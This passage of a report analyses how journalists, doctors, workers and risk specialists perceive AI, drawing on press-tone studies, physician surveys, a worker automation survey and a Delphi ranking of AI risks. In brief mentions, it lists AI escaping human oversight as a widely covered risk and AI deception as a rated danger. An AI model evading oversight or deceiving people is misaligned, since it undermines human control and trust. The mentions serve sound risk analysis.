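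Those articles are from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Two newer analyses cover 2025 and 2026. For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg classified 498 Danish articles by hand. For *Perceptions of AI* (2026), Sanchis analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets around the world.

| Tone | Danish articles on AI in companies, 2025 | Worldwide coverage, 2025 | Worldwide coverage, January–June 2026 |
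|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 47% | 57% | 47% |
| Neutral or mixed | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| Negative | 21% | 13% | 28% |

Sanchis also counted mentions of opportunities and of risks. Opportunities made up 67% of the total in the first half of 2026, down from 72% in 2025.

Her report is the weaker source. She works for CARMA, which sells media analysis to companies' public relations departments, and the report doesn't explain how articles were judged to be positive. The two periods also cover different countries. CARMA's *Hype, hope or harm?* drew its 2025 figures from 37 markets, while the 2026 figures come from 45. European outlets described AI's risks as more severe than outlets elsewhere did, so a change in the mix of countries could explain part of the shift in tone. But the negative share more than doubled, and only a very large change in the mix could explain all of that.

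Vestergaard and colleagues used a clear but narrow method in their Danish study, judging tone from the headline and subheading alone and including only articles about AI in Danish companies. More than half of the articles were about strategy and technology, and these tended to be positive, while articles about employees or regulation were more critical. Trade publications were more positive than other media. If a newspaper assigns AI mainly to its business desk, its coverage will probably look optimistic even if its journalists are not optimistic about AI.

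Someone who judged AI's progress from the Danish articles would probably overestimate how far it had spread, even if every article was accurate. Vestergaard and colleagues cite European Commission statistics showing that fewer than half of Danish companies (42%) used AI in 2025, yet articles about companies with little or no AI were rare. Reporters usually have more to write about when a company introduces a chatbot than when it carries on as before.

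### Events, countries and quoted sources

Coverage can change quickly without any journalist changing their mind about AI. Sanchis reports that articles on military AI surged after conflict broke out between the US and Iran. Anthropic's share of all mentions of AI companies rose from 4% to 17% after it clashed with the US government. In 2025 the risk that got the most coverage was AI escaping human oversight, but in the first half of 2026 coverage moved towards cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. This shift probably reflects the news of those months more than reporters' views about which danger was most likely.

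*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found that outlets in different countries emphasised different risks, as did left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the US. Across the whole sample, outlets gave the most attention to social, economic and environmental risks. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, similarly found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

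Even a simple count of alarming stories can mislead about how worried the press is, because the count can rise while the stories' share of AI coverage falls. The OECD, which tracks reports of harm from AI, notes that such incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if AI articles increased from 10,000 a month to 40,000, and articles about incidents from 500 to 1,200, readers would see more than twice as many stories about AI going wrong, but the share of AI articles about incidents would drop from 5% to 3%.

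Company executives are the most frequently quoted group in AI coverage. In Sanchis's figures for early 2026, chief executives made up 30% of commentators and other senior executives 25%, compared with 22% for regulators, 14% for academics and 1% for trade unions. (Sanchis writes in her summary that chief executives made up almost half, which doesn't match her chart.) Articles with comments from chief executives were the most positive, and those with comments from journalists were the most negative.

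Vicsek and colleagues found a related pattern with a better-documented method. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. Such a pattern can move the overall tone by itself. Suppose that 70% of articles quoting only AI companies are positive, compared with 30% of the rest. If company-only articles make up 60% of coverage, then

$$0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 54\%$$

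of all articles will be positive. If editors ask for more outside voices and the company-only share falls to 40%, the positive share will drop to 46%, with no change in anyone's opinion of AI.

UK journalists in the survey were four times as likely to call AI a large threat to their profession as a large opportunity, while news coverage of AI worldwide was more often positive than negative. These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different subjects and countries. But inferring journalists' feelings about AI from the tone of their articles would probably have given the wrong answer.

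### Does the press repeat company claims or underrate AI?

Critics of AI coverage have complained for years that reporters rely too heavily on the industry. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of coverage in six UK news outlets, well before ChatGPT's release. Most articles were tied to the industry's concerns, and companies supplied more sources than any other group. Articles often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do and presented AI as a good solution to public problems.

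The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* argues that research broadly supports this complaint, though some reporters and outlets do much better. It quotes David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, who rated media reporting on AI at "around two out of 10". He objected that the media treat AI as one thing when it is many.

Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* adds that a poor choice of sources can lead journalists to exaggerate AI's benefits, as in headlines that it will diagnose diseases, or dramatise its risks, as in headlines that it can think for itself. Both kinds of headline distract readers from the harm that existing systems do. On this view, a frightening article can be as useful to an AI company as an admiring one, because both make the product sound powerful.

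Other commentators think the greater danger is complacency. In a New York Times column in March 2025, Kevin Roose predicted that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and argued that committed sceptics were giving people a false sense of security. Ezra Klein wrote in the same newspaper that month that people from AI companies and government kept telling him AGI was two or three years away, and that he thought they were right. In December 2024, Casey Newton argued in his newsletter Platformer that believing AI is fake and useless is comforting but wrong, and leaves people unprepared for its dangers.

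The two camps disagree most clearly about how much to trust insiders. Klein treats what company staff and officials tell him as important evidence, because they see systems before the public does. The critics say these people have a stake in the matter, so their claims need checking. Both points are reasonable, and a journalist can take the insiders' warnings seriously while still asking for a test that outsiders can repeat.

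Research on news coverage only partly supports the critics who say it hypes AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023 was more critical than the charge of hype implies. Vicsek and colleagues also found a cautious tone in three leading American newspapers, with more attention to present uses than to speculation about the future. These are prestigious newspapers with specialist staff, so smaller outlets that depend on press releases may still deserve the criticism.

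Events since early 2025 have supported both sides. AI's results in mathematics far exceeded most forecasters' expectations, so readers who had been told that progress was about to stall were badly informed. But most researchers in the Cybernews survey didn't think that even AGI existed by October 2026, so reporters who repeated Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 without comment also misled their readers. Klein's two or three years haven't passed yet, and neither has the deadline for Roose's prediction about what companies will claim.

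Press coverage could easily have both faults, since a newspaper can quote too many executives about future products and still underestimate what existing ones can do. Most content analyses measure an article's tone, which can't show whether its claims about AI were right. Researchers could check the claims by collecting every dated, testable statement about AI from a few hundred articles published in 2023, and recording who made it and whether the reporter questioned it. They could then count how many company promises had failed and how many statements that AI "can't" do something had become false by 2026.

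## Doctors, lawyers, scientists and public officials

Journalists' low opinion of AI in journalism may be part of a wider tendency to judge AI more harshly in one's own field. People know their own work well enough to notice subtle mistakes, and they have a livelihood to protect. The simplest test would be to ask the same people about AI in their own job and in other jobs, but surveys of a single profession usually cover only that profession's work. The available evidence suggests that doctors are fairly optimistic about AI in medicine, while opinions in other occupations depend heavily on the task.

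### Doctors and their patients

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 US doctors, who answered between 15 January and 2 February. The median respondent had practised for 20 years and spent 35 hours a week caring for patients.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives an advantage in caring for patients | 65% | 69% | 76% |
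| More excited than concerned about AI at work | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Use at least one kind of AI tool in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |

In 2026 another 40% of doctors were equally excited and concerned, which leaves about 23% who were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center found that 51% of the US public and 15% of AI specialists were more concerned than excited, so doctors seem closer to the specialists. However, the doctors were answering about AI in their professional lives, while Pew's respondents were answering about AI in daily life, more than a year earlier.

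The wording of the first question in the table may have encouraged favourable answers. The American Medical Association asked how much of an advantage AI tools give doctors in caring for patients, without mentioning that they might be a disadvantage. Its summary also overstates use, because its figure of over 80% includes the 9% of doctors who didn't know which AI tools their practice had. The report gives no response rate, and the 2026 results include partly completed questionnaires, which the earlier results left out.

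Doctors expect AI to help most with efficiency and diagnosis, but only 17% use it to assist with diagnosis, compared with 39% who use it to summarise research and standards of care. Their optimism about diagnosis must therefore come largely from sources outside their own practice, such as published trials or colleagues' reports.

They worry much more about other people's skills than about their own. When the American Medical Association asked how concerned they were that AI would lead to a loss of skills, 70% were concerned about medical students and trainee doctors, 40% about colleagues and 28% about themselves. The worry about trainees makes sense, since they might never learn to do what AI does for them. The gap between colleagues and oneself looks like overconfidence, because every respondent is somebody else's colleague. But a doctor may mean that *some* of her colleagues will lose skills.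 If each of 25 colleagues independently has a 10% chance of getting worse at the job, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%.$$

She could therefore worry about her colleagues while putting her own risk at the same 10%.

Doctors are also wary of patients using AI. Nearly half would never or rarely want patients to use it to interpret pathology results (49%) or radiology scans (46%), though 68% would like them to use it, at least sometimes, for questions about medicines and side effects. Some of this wariness may be professional protectiveness, but most patients can't check AI's reading of a scan the way a doctor can. Many software engineers likewise trust AI's output only if they can easily verify it.

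Of ten areas in the survey, patient privacy was the only one where more doctors expected AI to do harm than good. 71% were worried about privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% when using the institution's own. Among seven possible regulatory measures, doctors most often gave first place to clear rules about who is legally liable when AI causes harm.

### What workers want and what specialists think AI can do

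In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) compared workers' wishes with AI specialists' judgements, task by task. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, recruited mostly through the online platforms Prolific and Upwork. They took the tasks from a US Department of Labor database and kept only those that people can do on a computer.

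Workers rated tasks from their own occupation that they had done before. After answering questions about job security and how much they enjoyed the task, they rated how much they would want an AI system to do it for them completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). A group of 52 AI specialists (doctoral students, academics and industry staff) used the same scale to rate how well current AI could do each task.

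The workers' average rating was above 3 for 46% of the 844 tasks. Their ratings of what they wanted correlated only weakly with ratings of what the specialists thought possible (rank correlation 0.17).

Stanford (2025) reports that workers wanted to hand over monitoring budgets and creating production schedules, but the specialists judged that AI couldn't yet do either. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) names logistics analysts and municipal court clerks among the occupations with tasks that AI could do but workers would rather keep. For logistics analysts, one of these is probably contacting possible suppliers to find out what materials they have, which they scored only 1.5, compared with 4.3 for applying analytical methods to logistics operations.

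Workers rated what they wanted and specialists rated what was possible, so these mismatches don't mean that the two groups disagree about AI. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or that made them fear for their jobs.

Shao and colleagues also asked both groups how much human involvement each task needs, and on this question their answers can conflict. The scale runs from 1, where AI does the task alone, through 3, an equal partnership, to 5, where AI can't function without continuous human involvement. The researchers call the workers' ratings the level they desire, but they asked the workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". So the two groups answered nearly the same question about the same tasks, which is rare in this field.

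Workers and the specialists chose the same level of human involvement for 27% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the specialists for 47.5% of tasks and a lower level for about 26%. People therefore tend to see their own work as harder to automate than outsiders do, but there are many exceptions.

Either side could be right, because workers know parts of the job that a one-line description leaves out, while specialists know more about what the software can do. For computer programmers' tasks, the specialists most often chose level 1, meaning that AI could do the work alone. They may have overestimated AI, since it slowed experienced developers down in METR's first trial at about the same time.

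### Chores and crafts

Some of the ratings allow a rough version of the test that single-profession surveys lack, because they cover similar work that is a chore in one occupation and the main skill in another. On a five-point scale, online merchants gave 4.4 to having AI calculate their revenue and expenses, while accountants gave 1.75 to having it prepare, examine or analyse accounting records. The gap is very large, although the tasks aren't identical, since an accountant also has to check that records meet professional standards.

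Editors similarly rated having AI write articles at 1.6, and graphic designers rated having it create designs at 1.8. Workers in the arts, design and media wanted AI to take over only 17% of tasks.

After Shao and colleagues adjusted for other traits, workers with more than ten years in their occupation wanted slightly more automation than those with one or two years, by about 0.2 points. Veteran software developers were more critical of AI than newer ones, but they were judging the quality of its output, which workers can doubt even when they want a task automated.

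Workers also expressed doubts about AI's quality more often than fear of unemployment. When they described how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or abilities (about 13% of all the workers), and 23% mentioned losing their jobs (about 6%).

The scores for single tasks are unreliable. In the researchers' own statistical model, differences between tasks account for only about 5% of the variation that remains after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. The total number of ratings allows an average of about eight per task at most. With eight, the share of the variation in task averages that comes from the tasks themselves is

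$$\frac{8 \times 0.05}{1 + 7 \times 0.05} \approx 30\%.$$

Most of the difference between two tasks' scores therefore depends on who happened to rate them. This noise also lowers measured correlations, so the true correlation between what workers want and what AI can do is probably higher than 0.17.

### Lawyers and scientists

Lawyers are among the ten occupations where workers and AI specialists differed most about human involvement. The lawyers most often chose an equal partnership with AI, while the specialists most often thought AI would need only minimal human input. Legal responsibility might explain the difference. A lawyer has to answer for mistakes in a contract whoever drafted it, so she may count checking it as necessary work, while a specialist may consider only whether the software can produce the draft. But Shao and colleagues surveyed only about ten lawyers, too few to represent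 the profession.

Scientists were keen to hand over the routine work around research. Statisticians gave a score of 4.5 to having AI report their results in graphs and tables. Bioinformatics scientists gave 4.2 to having it handle genetic databases, and computer scientists gave 4.2 to having it manage budgets. This is probably the same budget task that specialists thought AI couldn't yet do.

Unlike lawyers, aerospace engineers chose less human involvement than the specialists did. They most often chose an equal partnership, while the specialists most often thought that AI couldn't function without continuous human involvement. The specialists mostly chose that level for only one other occupation, mathematician. AI's mathematical results since then make this look like an underestimate of AI, at least for solving problems set by others. Success on benchmark problems is weaker evidence about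 other parts of a mathematician's job, such as teaching, choosing which problems are worth solving and judging other people's proofs.

### What risk specialists fear most

The doctors and workers in these surveys judged tools they might use themselves. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead had 272 specialists compare 24 dangers to society, from biased decisions to AI-designed weapons. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three monthly rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

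Specialists qualified if they had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. About 45% of those who listed an employer worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only 5% worked in government and 4% at leading AI companies.

For each danger, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like privacy or democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments continue as they are, and once assuming practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the panel's averages for the five dangers with the highest expected severity.

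| Danger | Severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
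| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without extra precautions, 18 of the 24 dangers had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with precautions, none fell below 5%.

The answer format may have inflated these figures. A participant who had no idea and spread the points evenly would put 20 on catastrophe, almost as many as the panel gave its most serious danger. The averages vary between dangers, so the answers aren't pure guesswork. But the format gives people a reason to put at least a few points in every box, which could help explain why even AI that works less well for some groups got 5% or more.

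Readers also can't add the percentages together. If 18 dangers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

If the dangers overlapped so completely that one event would count under every heading, the combined probability would be only 10%. They do overlap, since an AI-designed virus could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring one.

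Specialists may exaggerate the dangers they study. In this study, participants rated only the dangers within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, and the researchers acknowledge that these people may be especially worried. However, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all participants chose their top three concerns from the full list, but twentieth in the severity ratings of those who knew the subject. The two questions measure different things, so this is only a hint that knowing a danger well can make it seem less alarming.

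### Similar words for very different disasters

The panel's probabilities seem to contradict the forecasts in earlier studies, but most of the gap could come from definitions.

| Study | What counts | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT panel, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable social damage | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
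| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | The same death toll from an AI-related disaster | 2030 | 1% (median) |
| LEAP experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

The first figure is about 60 times the second, but the two studies defined catastrophe differently. The tournament required the deaths of 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, which is about 800 times the first study's death threshold. It also didn't count financial losses, so a wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe only in the first study.

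The MIT figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, while the others are medians. The MIT panel may well be more worried than the tournament's specialists were, but these figures aren't comparable enough to measure the difference.

### Why a ranking isn't a probability

Many risk surveys ask people to rank dangers because ranking is quicker than estimating probabilities. Suppose a survey asks a group of officials and a group of business executives to name the three greatest threats of the next ten years, and their private estimates are as follows.

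| Chance of serious harm within ten years | Officials | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| War between major powers | 40% | 4% |
| Financial collapse | 30% | 3% |
| AI | 20% | 1% |

The officials think serious harm from AI is 20 times as likely as the executives do, but both groups rank AI third, so someone reporting on the survey could truthfully say that they agree. If the officials became less worried about war and finance, AI could rise to first place in their ranking even if none of them changed their mind about AI.

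The MIT results have a milder version of this problem. Dangerous capabilities rank first by severity and false information fifth, but their scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, far too little to support a confident ranking. Their chances of catastrophe differ much more, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Severity scores combine all five levels of harm, so a danger that will almost certainly do moderate damage can score nearly as high as one that will probably do little but might be disastrous.

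The percentage for each danger is the share of participants who named it a top-three concern, not the probability that it will happen. The most common choice, cyberattacks and weapons, was named by 26.8% of participants. That is only about twice the 12.5% each danger would have received if everyone had picked three of the 24 at random. A list of the top five concerns would therefore make the panel seem to agree much more than it did about what matters most.

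### Which sectors are most exposed

Saeri and colleagues also asked their panel how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each danger. The panel rated information (which includes publishing and broadcasting), finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. It rated health care highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI. Doctors picked out privacy too, but they were judging whether AI tools would help or harm rather than how vulnerable the sector is.

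Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and the panel considered finance one of the most exposed sectors. The researchers say the bank had no influence on the analysis. Two of its employees are among the paper's many authors, most of whom served on the panel, but two people could hardly have changed the averages of so large a group.

These differences are between the sectors that participants judged. The paper doesn't report whether answers differed between participants who were academics, company staff or officials. That comparison would have been weak for the smaller groups. Only nine participants came from leading AI companies, so one changed answer would move a percentage for that group by 11 points.

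### Governments as seen by specialists, and by their own clerks

For most of the dangers, the panel gave governments, regulators and standards bodies median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. It rated companies that develop general-purpose AI similarly, and rated users and the wider public, whom it considered most vulnerable, much lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that voluntary action by companies won't be enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the burden alone even though everyone benefits.

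Most of the AI specialists surveyed by Pew Research Center had little confidence in the US government's ability to do this. The two groups are different, but their answers suggest that many experts want governments to lead on AI safety but doubt they can do it well. The MIT panel also considered governance failure one of the more serious dangers, with a chance of catastrophe of about 14% to 17%.

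Only 12 panel members said they worked in government, so the panel's view of government is an outside one. An official who has to enforce a new AI law may worry most about staffing or legal challenges, which a university researcher could easily overlook.

The public employees in Shao and colleagues' survey had more immediate concerns. Court, municipal and licence clerks rated having AI tell people when to appear in court at 4.3, although other tasks in their job were among those that workers preferred to keep. Such clerks may be the first in government to find out whether an AI system works, but they seldom decide whether to buy it or how to regulate it.
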